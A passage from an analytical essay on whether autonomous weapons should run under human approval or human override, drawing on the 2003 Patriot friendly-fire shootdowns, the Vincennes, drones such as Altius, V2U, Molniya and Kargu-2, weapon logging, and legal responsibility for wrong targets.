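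The 2012 text also required testing and other measures to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons completed engagements in the time their commanders and operators intended. If they could not, they had to end the engagement or request further input from an operator. A weapon whose link had failed could not request input, so it would have had to end the engagement. But this rule applied to engagements that overran, and it did not forbid a supervised weapon from starting a new engagement within its planned two hours after losing contact with its supervisor.

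### Missiles at sea and trucks in farmland

Override is easiest to justify when the weapon is shooting down missiles heading for a ship in waters the crew know to be clear. Few harmless things fly low and fast straight at a warship, so the software will seldom pick a wrong target. The targets are machines, so nobody has to judge whether a person is surrendering. The crew would shoot down any anti-ship missile, so they don't need to judge each one separately. And the missile might arrive before anyone could approve the shot.

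The Department of Defense and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots disagree about much else, but both have accepted some version of this case. The department's 2012 text let supervised autonomous weapons skip a special senior review if they defended crewed bases or vehicles against very sudden or numerous attacks and did not select humans as targets. The campaign, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them.

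Bode and Watts reject this reassurance. They ask how anyone could deliberate and abort an attack within six seconds, and they argue that decades of using such systems have quietly led governments to accept a minimal human role. They are right that the override is the weakest of the campaign's three reasons. With a six-second response, nearly all the protection comes from the clear area and the narrow choice of targets, so the case depends on both. The current Phalanx can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones, and a small boat may be carrying fishermen. If the crew let it fire automatically at boats, the argument for automatic fire against incoming missiles would no longer apply. In 2003, Patriot crews operating in airspace shared with friendly aircraft shot down two of them.

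The 2023 directive widens the American exemption. Breaking Defense reported that supervised systems that protect unmanned vehicles are now also exempt from senior review, provided that they target equipment and not personnel. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the outlet that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Much of the reason for accepting override doesn't apply to unmanned vehicles, because an attack that gets through would destroy a machine but kill no crew.

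The case for override is weaker in nearly every respect when a weapon is used among civilians. Many harmless vehicles resemble military ones, so p rises. A sensor can detect a truck but not who is inside, or a rifle but not whether the person holding it is trying to surrender. The surroundings also change after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that weapons that circle in search of targets, work in swarms or learn their own rules should be under stricter control, because these features make them harder to predict.

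Defenders of override can reply that people already attack things they cannot see. *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night through cloud. The pilot does not see the target, and other people have gathered the intelligence and made the legal assessment. The post concludes that control is spread across many people, which is a good reason not to judge an attack only by what the last person does. But in the pilot's case people had examined the specific target, which nobody does when a weapon that searches for its own targets finds a truck.

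Defence against drones over a town falls in between. The incoming drones are machines and arrive fast, but an air ambulance may be in the same sky, and anything the weapon shoots down will fall on the town. Override may still be justified if the attack is heavy enough, but only with much tighter limits on height, speed and direction than a ship would need at sea.

The need for speed is the argument most likely to extend the use of override beyond air defence. NDTV reports that the American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says the pace of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". This is persuasive where the attack itself takes seconds, but most targets on the ground allow more time. A rocket launcher that will drive off in five minutes is urgent, but five minutes is 25 times as long as the 12-second window, long enough for a reviewer to check a good deal.

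## What human supervisors of automatic weapons have done

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the first case, human approval failed to prevent the mistake because the crew apparently decided to fire. In the second, the system probably fired automatically after an officer gave an order that he did not expect to make it fire, and human override failed to stop it.

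### One minute to judge a Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it on their display as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a coded identification query and received no answer. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the missile killed both men on board.

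The display was wrong because the criteria in the Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft did not answer because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

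The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes a finding that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training.

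Sources disagree about the firing mode. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew "fired in perceived self-defense". Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe both of the 2003 shootdowns as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. The batteries may have used automatic mode for ballistic missiles and left other targets to the crew, which would explain the disagreement. The official accounts are better evidence than the slides, so the Tornado shootdown is best treated as a failure of approval. The British summary calls the battery "autonomous" only in the sense that it was working without a proper link to its headquarters.

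### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted every shot checked before it was fired. According to Hawley, who later studied the shootdowns for the Army, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, this added an approval step to an automatic weapon.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 from central Iraq back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, where staff also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later the crew of a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and decided that their battery was its target. Each report made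 the people at the other sites more confident that they were tracking a missile.

There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory. If that happened here, the second report was poor confirmation of the first. For example, if each of two batteries wrongly reports a missile once in 100 passes by a friendly aircraft, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft once in 10,000 passes. If a single cause always produces the mistake in both batteries, they will be wrong together once in 100 passes.

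The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Because they were in that mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile but found White's jet, and the interceptor destroyed it.

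The Washington Post reported instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, describes an order putting the battery on "launch status", followed by the launch of two missiles. It adds that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's account better, so automatic fire is the more likely explanation.

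An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise first that his order had fired missiles, and then that the target was false. Central Command eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone.

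The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was much stricter than the first approval step, which an officer had misunderstood, and Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain such permission, and that it was lucky no more came. If more had come, the rule could have left troops undefended.

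### The Vincennes had the right data

People can also make the fatal mistake themselves. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter over the Strait of Hormuz. The captain decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner. This was neither override nor approval in the strict sense, because the ship's Aegis system could not determine the type of aircraft and did not nominate it as a target.

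The crew of USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, USS Stark, had held his fire against an Iraqi jet, which then killed 37 of his sailors, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot. The airliner's pilot did not answer radio warnings, although Bode and Watts cite later reports that he was probably not monitoring the channels the Vincennes used.

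About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. During that time Aegis correctly showed it climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them. Ding gives two possible explanations. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 then passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have got accurate data about the American aircraft. Alternatively, someone may have read the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude.

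The display made either mistake hard to catch. It did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had fought unsuccessfully in the 1970s for the display to include the rate of change.

The nearby frigate USS Sides received the same radar data through a link. Its captain did not authorise a shot, because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. His specialists recognised its civilian transponder code at almost the same moment that the Vincennes fired.

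Human decision was therefore a good safeguard on one ship and caused the disaster on the other. It is also easy to blame automation for mistakes that people make without it. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, recalls that American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had misidentified the helicopters themselves. A fair comparison would set automatic fire against real officers, who make mistakes under pressure, not against a calm officer with perfect information. Still, Aegis could not have recognised an airliner by itself, so the airliner disaster is no argument for letting it fire automatically.

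### Long watches and sudden alarms

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Figures from the invasion suggest that even this understates the boredom. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, about 60 Patriot batteries took part in a 30-day campaign, which makes 1,800 days of watching if all were present throughout. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. At that rate, an average battery would engage something about once in 160 days, and a friendly aircraft about once in two and a half years. The crew would then have a minute or less to realise that the aircraft was friendly.

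Hawley draws on decades of research and experience with automated systems to describe how supervising them affects people. Supervisors cannot stay highly alert for long while nothing unusual happens. A long run of correct decisions by the machine makes them complacent, and they stop making sensible checks. When something goes wrong, they notice it later than people who were in control would, and they need longer to work out what is happening and take over. Over months or years they also lose skills they no longer practise. Simulators help only partly, because the rare, extreme situations in which people have to intervene are the hardest to train for.

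Hawley gives the direction of these effects but doesn't estimate how many seconds a bored supervisor loses. Even a short delay could matter. In the earlier example, the supervisor needs 11 seconds of a 12-second override window, so taking two extra seconds to notice the alert would make the order too late. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. That is short compared with the time it takes to understand a misleading display.

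Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that fatigue and overload can make an operator's intervention more symbolic than real. Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for the job.

Patriot crews did sometimes see false alarms in 2003, however. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS reporter who visited Patriot command posts during the invasion. He saw the system report incoming missiles that did not exist or were really American aircraft. Once, everyone was staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" This is one reporter's recollection, but it is a rare description of someone, in this case from outside the room, stepping in to prevent a mistaken shot. It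 also suggests that crews saw enough false alarms to learn to doubt the system, if their instructors had encouraged them to.

The power to approve or veto shots does not help when a system fails to track the incoming missile. During the Gulf War of 1991, a Patriot air defense system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding explains that a timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

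### Few accidents or few shots

Bode and Watts think cases like these reflect a wider pattern in air defence. They catalogued 28 systems and studied several accidents in detail. They argue that as upgrades automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and were left with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. Their main conclusion is that this practice has set a low standard for human control, which undercuts the higher one diplomats have been trying to negotiate.

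They want international law to require the people who control a specific attack to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, to understand the situation adequately, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. They also want people to be able to abort the attack, and they consider strict training necessary but not always enough.

Bode and Watts have stronger evidence on how hard the supervisor's job is than on how often supervisors fail. They studied accidents, so their cases leave out the times a supervisor stopped a mistaken engagement. Some of their cases are also weak evidence about override. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine and killed 298 people, and in 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176. Bode and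 Watts do not establish that either system was in automatic mode. The Buk launcher was apparently working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it, so its crew, like the one that shot down the Tornado, probably knew very little about the aircraft.

Defenders of these systems can reply that accidents are rare and that armed forces learn from them. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties.

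But two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. As with the invented list of suspected fighters, a low error rate produced a large share of mistakes, here because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. To keep mistakes to 1% of its engagements, with nine real missiles to shoot at, Patriot would have had to hit no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It asked for operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

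Armed forces made changes. After the Vincennes, the US Navy ran a seven-year research project and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of transponder failure. The US Army added more oversight of Patriot's firing decisions. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong.

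He also reports that, as of 2017, training was not substantially longer and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares Patriot with Aegis and similarly concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias, but accidents remain possible, particularly under stress.

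More recent accidents support that caution. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, Navy investigators found that the accident was entirely avoidable and that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to it. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* adds that the ship had too few chances to train with the rest of its carrier group.

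In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, as U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced. All six airmen survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* left open whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had fired. The shootdowns are not known to have involved automatic fire, so they are not evidence against override in particular. They show that telling friend from foe was still a problem more than 20 years after a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

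The reply to Bode and Watts is therefore partly right. Armed forces have learned from their accidents, and two lost aircraft in 41,000 sorties is a low rate. But a low accident rate does not show that supervisors are good at catching mistakes, because the software may have made few. To judge the supervisors, one would need to know how many mistaken engagements they stopped as well as how many they let through.

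### Which kinds of control failed

The six questions about meaningful control give fairly similar answers in the three best-documented cases.

| Question | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information? | Very little | A second battery's report, probably not independent | Yes, but the crew misread it |
| Understanding of the system? | Poor on false alarms | No: the director did not expect "ready" to mean "fire" | Poor: the crew missed the changed track number, if that was the cause |
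| Time to think? | About a minute | Very little, then under ten seconds to abort | About four minutes |
| Authority to refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to change the outcome? | Yes | Yes, but briefly | Yes |
| Answerable afterwards? | Inquiries found that the crew followed the rules | A board proposed a reprimand, but nobody was disciplined | Inquiries mainly blamed human error |

In all three cases, the people in charge had the authority to hold fire, and the Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The clearest failures were in information and understanding. Time mattered too, but the Vincennes crew had far more of it than most supervisors of automatic weapons get, and they still did not notice that their reports contradicted the data on their screens.

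Much of this was outside the operator's control. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the Patriot's classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training, the missing communications equipment and the Tornado's route home. Other people had settled nearly all of these before the crew's one minute began. Investigators do not always look that far back. Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the Pentagon's report on the Vincennes and none to RCA.

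## Weapons that can switch between approval and override

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders twice tightened the rules for firing Patriot without changing the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to argue that a system's role can depend on its configuration, its rules of engagement and its commanders rather than on its intrinsic properties.

Hardware still limits what is possible, since nobody can call off a drone that has no receiver. A setting determines what the weapon does if nobody intervenes, and orders govern how people use that setting. Those orders work only when people know the current setting, and the officer whose order led to Lieutenant White's death apparently did not know it.

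### Altius and the permission setting

The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, is a small tube-launched drone that can carry a warhead. Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* quotes the company calling the platform autonomous and claiming that it had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike". Tan reports that Anduril marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone could carry out a whole mission while a person watched and could intervene.

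Anduril's accounts of how people use the drone sound more like approval. In Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), the interviewer asked Stephens, a co-founder, whether a person decides on the strike, and he answered "Yeah, absolutely." In The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), the company said that an operator orders the strike after the system has found a target, and that the drone's software then manages the final part of the attack. In a 2023 demonstration, two drones searched for signals and found an anti-aircraft missile site. A soldier marked it as hostile and authorised the strike.

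Tan concludes that a weapon capable of operating autonomously is reportedly used semi-autonomously. That is probably right, but most of the evidence comes from Anduril, which has reasons to stress autonomy to buyers and restraint to journalists.

Anduril's drones run on software called Lattice, in which human approval can be an option on a planning screen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a simulated air battle in which planners could require the drones to request permission before engaging. One drone did so, and an engineer told it to engage. Without that requirement, the drones would presumably have attacked without asking. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes Lattice as having a "human-on-the-loop architecture", but "in the loop" could also be accurate when planners require approval.

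### When the link drops after a person has chosen

An operator picks out a truck on a video feed and locks a drone onto it. If jamming then cuts the link, many drones will still finish the attack. Michael Carey, who runs the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that in Ukraine the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, so the operator decides no earlier before impact than an artillery officer whose shells take half a minute to land. This is still approval because a person chose that target, but once the link is cut, nobody can call off the drone if a child runs up to the truck.

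A weapon no longer operates under human approval if its software chooses a new target after a person has approved one. For example, a truck that an operator has approved as a drone's target may drive behind a barn, and a similar truck may come out on the other side. If the drone attacks whatever best matches its stored picture, it may hit the second truck, which nobody approved. Designers could make the drone abort whenever it loses sight of its target for more than a second or two, but more attacks would then fail.

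Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, raised the same issue on a larger scale. According to Tan, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing its signal, identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact. The attack is well documented, but the division of labour between operators and software is harder to check because Ukraine ran the operation and holds the records. Tan does not report how many drones lost their link, or whether any of them then picked an aircraft that no operator had chosen. Even if some did, the operators' approval still covered most of what mattered, because parked military aircraft stay in place and few civilians are near them.

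### Ten tanks, 20 minutes later

Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance detects such a formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. Tan asks whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

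Suppose someone sees ten tanks, each able to drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction. After 2 minutes they are all within 1 kilometre of where they were last seen, but after 20 minutes they may be up to 10 kilometres away. Making the delay ten times as long makes the search area a hundred times as large. Suppose also that every 10 square kilometres contains one other vehicle that the software would mistake for one of the ten, such as a tank from another unit or a bulldozer.

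| Minutes since the last sighting | Area to search (square km) | Other vehicles that match | Share of matches that belong to the approved ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 84% |
| 10 | 79 | 8 | 56% |
| 20 | 314 | 31 | 24% |

After 20 minutes, about three quarters of the vehicles the drones would recognise as targets are ones nobody approved. The table probably overstates the problem, because real tanks do not spread out this evenly and many would stop in the nearest wood. But the approval clearly gets weaker with every minute that nobody is watching the tanks.

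Tan considers it uncertain whether the drones may search and thinks the search would arguably break the chain of human judgement, but a firmer answer seems possible. The approval covers a tank only as long as the drones can tell it from tanks outside the formation. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each of the ten tanks since the first sighting, the scattering changes little. Otherwise, the swarm is looking for any tank in the area. A type of tank is not a specific group under the Pentagon's definition, so the weapon is then selecting the targets, and the brigade has to get a new approval or treat the swarm as an autonomous weapon.

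The approval can also lapse for a tank that certainly belongs to the formation. For example, a person may approve the attack while the tank is in an open field, and the tank may then park between two houses. The person will have weighed the danger to civilians only in the field. An approval should therefore expire when a tank leaves a stated area, as well as when the drones lose track of it.

A commander might object that enemy tanks are lawful targets whichever formation they belong to. That is a reasonable argument for letting drones hunt tanks in places without civilians, but it does not mean that anyone approved these particular tanks, and it does not address the danger to the driver of the bulldozer.

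### Russian drones without a radio

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence says can search for and select targets by itself. According to Interfax-Ukraine's summary of the intelligence findings, the drone carried a small computer built around a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia, and it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. It also had a modem that let a person fly it over the mobile phone network. With the modem, a V2U could attack under a person's direct control, under supervision or alone.

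Some later V2Us had no modem. According to the Ukrainian news site Telegraf, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist, wrote in September 2025 that he had come across a third captured V2U without one, which left it with no communication channel.

The best-documented facts about the V2U concern its parts, which investigators can photograph. If a drone has no radio of any kind, nobody can approve or stop its attack in flight. But this does not establish that the software selected the target, because a cruise missile can also fly without contact to coordinates that a person entered. The evidence that the V2U selects its own targets comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Beskrestnov also reported V2U attacks on crowds at a market, but this does not show whether the software chose the crowds or was aiming at something else.

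Other claims are even weaker. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia reportedly sends V2Us in groups of two to about six. Beskrestnov's accounts in the article suggest they can work together, but Ukrainian intelligence did not address this. In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

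Investigators have published more about a cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the findings of Ukrainian investigators and officials. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. An unencrypted Jetson Orin module in the drone that struck the city contained terrain images and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

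According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank. People chose the target if it was the station, leaving the software to choose only where to hit it, but the software chose the target if it was the tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the station, so the deaths are poor evidence about how well its software recognises targets.

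### What happened in Libya

The Turkish Kargu-2 became famous on much weaker evidence. It is a small quadcopter, made by the state-owned company STM, that dives into its target. In 2021 a UN panel of experts described how forces allied with Libya's government had pursued retreating troops the year before. The panel wrote that uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

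The panel described the weapons' programming, but not whether the data link was off during any attack or which weapon had killed whom. Howitzers and long-range missiles took part in the same fighting. Many news outlets concluded that a robot might have killed people without human control for the first time, but the panel did not. A drone also needs no data link to follow a target its operator chose. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that the Kargu-2 did only that.

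STM's advertising described learning software on the Kargu-2 drone that could act against vehicles and people. After the UN panel's report, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can cancel at any time before the attack, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir replied that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. UNIDIR puts little trust in contractors' boasts about AI or in denials from accused parties. The panel's report is reasonable evidence that someone sent weapons to Libya that could attack without a link to an operator, but it does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and killed anyone by itself.

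### What an inspector could find

Witnesses in Libya could not have told whether a Kargu-2 was being used autonomously. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn notes, in an article that Rešlová reprints, that the weapon looks exactly the same when used manually. Examining the weapon helps, but each finding leaves some uncertainty.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or modem | Nobody could approve or stop the attack in flight | Whether a person chose the exact target before launch |
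| A working antenna | A person could have been in contact | Whether anyone was, and whether the weapon waited for them |
| Code that recognises trucks | The software could find trucks | Whether it attacked them or only highlighted them for an operator |
| No radio signals during the attack | The weapon was probably not sending video to anyone | Whether a person had already locked it onto a target |
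| A setting that requires permission | The weapon asked before firing when the inspector saw it | Whether the setting was the same on the day of the attack |

Records made during the attack would be much better evidence. A useful log would contain the weapon's mode, who last changed it, the state of the link, the picture on the operator's screen, and the times of the software's proposal, the person's answer and the shot. If a person accepted the particular object as a target before the weapon fired, the army used approval. If the software raised an alert and the weapon fired without an answer, the army used override if someone could have stopped the weapon, or left it unsupervised if no one could. The times would also show whether an approval took only two seconds.

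Such logs are hard to keep, and even harder to trust. An attack drone usually destroys its memory when it explodes, and it cannot send a log after it loses its link to the control station. The station can store everything up to the loss of contact. That record would show which truck the operator approved but not whether the drone later attacked another one.

The army that fired the weapon also holds the log and could edit it. It could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body, so that anyone checking the logs could detect later changes without the army publishing its secrets. But this would not reveal an attack that the army never logged.

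Carey would put more weight on records from before the launch. He wants commanders to decide how much autonomy a weapon may have in each part of the battlefield and for how long, so that every boundary has "an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry". An army can keep these records even if the drone never comes back. They would show what the commander allowed, but not what the drone did.

### Does approval slide into override?

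Carey believes the war in Ukraine has left the requirement that a person approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". Jamming cuts the communication links needed for approval, and where the links survive, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review. The Cipher Brief argues that cheap drones and AI have cut the time between detecting a target and firing from days to minutes, and that the number of drones limits what any person can authorise in time.

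Armies also want to save labour. According to CSIS, a typical strike by a single drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. If one person supervised several drones, most of these people would be free for other work.

But the same count is evidence that approval is still common, since a person makes the decision in a typical strike. Meduza reports that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. Beskrestnov says in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* that autonomous target selection is in the early stages of combat testing in both countries.

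Armies can also keep human approval, or return to it. Some drones, as Carey acknowledges, are controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam. After the 2003 accidents, American commanders moved Patriot towards more human approval. Operators reportedly use the Altius with more human control than its software needs.

Carey overstates his case when he writes that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. A drone that needs approval for each target attacks no new targets when it loses the link to its operator, and a rushed reviewer may still reject some wrong targets. He is more convincing about armies that present approvals given in seconds as real human judgement.

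Jamming and tempo also push armies in different directions. When there are many targets, override is attractive because one person can watch more attacks than they can approve. Jamming makes both approval and override impossible, so it leads armies towards weapons like the V2U without a modem. Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns jamming. Outside air defence, there is much less evidence that tempo alone has moved an army from approval to override, and it is largely plans and operators' complaints.

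Britain's position shows how an army could switch between approval and override without new hardware. Its 2022 policy promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, has since said that there must be a human in the loop, but that it must also be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Carey calls this a contradiction. It makes sense if approval is the normal setting and commanders may change it in an emergency, but then the protection depends on who may change the setting and whether anyone outside the unit finds out.

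## Who is responsible, and the moral arguments for each arrangement

Switching a weapon between human approval and human override changes who did what if it hits the wrong target. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025), Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers. Suppose an army uses it to guard a valley where a road crew is working. One evening the software classifies a bulldozer as a tank, and a missile kills the driver.

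### A lieutenant approves the shot

When a weapon needs human approval to attack, a lieutenant might see a grainy image and the words "tank, 92%" and approve the target the system proposed. She clearly authorized the attack, so her guilt depends on what she knew.

If she recognised a bulldozer and approved the strike anyway, she intended to attack a civilian. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. An honest belief that the vehicle was a tank normally rules out that intent, even if the belief was foolish.

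Recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is a harder case. Perhaps her instructors had told her about the bulldozers and she could see the road crew on her map, but she didn't ask for another look. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. Judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly read their statute as requiring proof that the accused at least knew the harm would follow in the ordinary course of events. The lieutenant would probably escape conviction there, but her own army could still punish her for neglecting her duty.

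If she had never learned about the bulldozers, she was at most careless, and carelessness by the person who fires is not generally a war crime.

Requiring approval gives investigators a record of who approved and when, but that record proves only what the reviewer did. A reviewer who saw nothing but a score also has a good defence, because the screen gave them no reason to doubt it. Reviewers are therefore harder to convict when the army shows them less information.

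### A sergeant fails to stop it

Under human override, a captain activates the weapon for two hours and a sergeant watches. The sergeant sees a symbol marked "tank", has 12 seconds to intervene, and does nothing.

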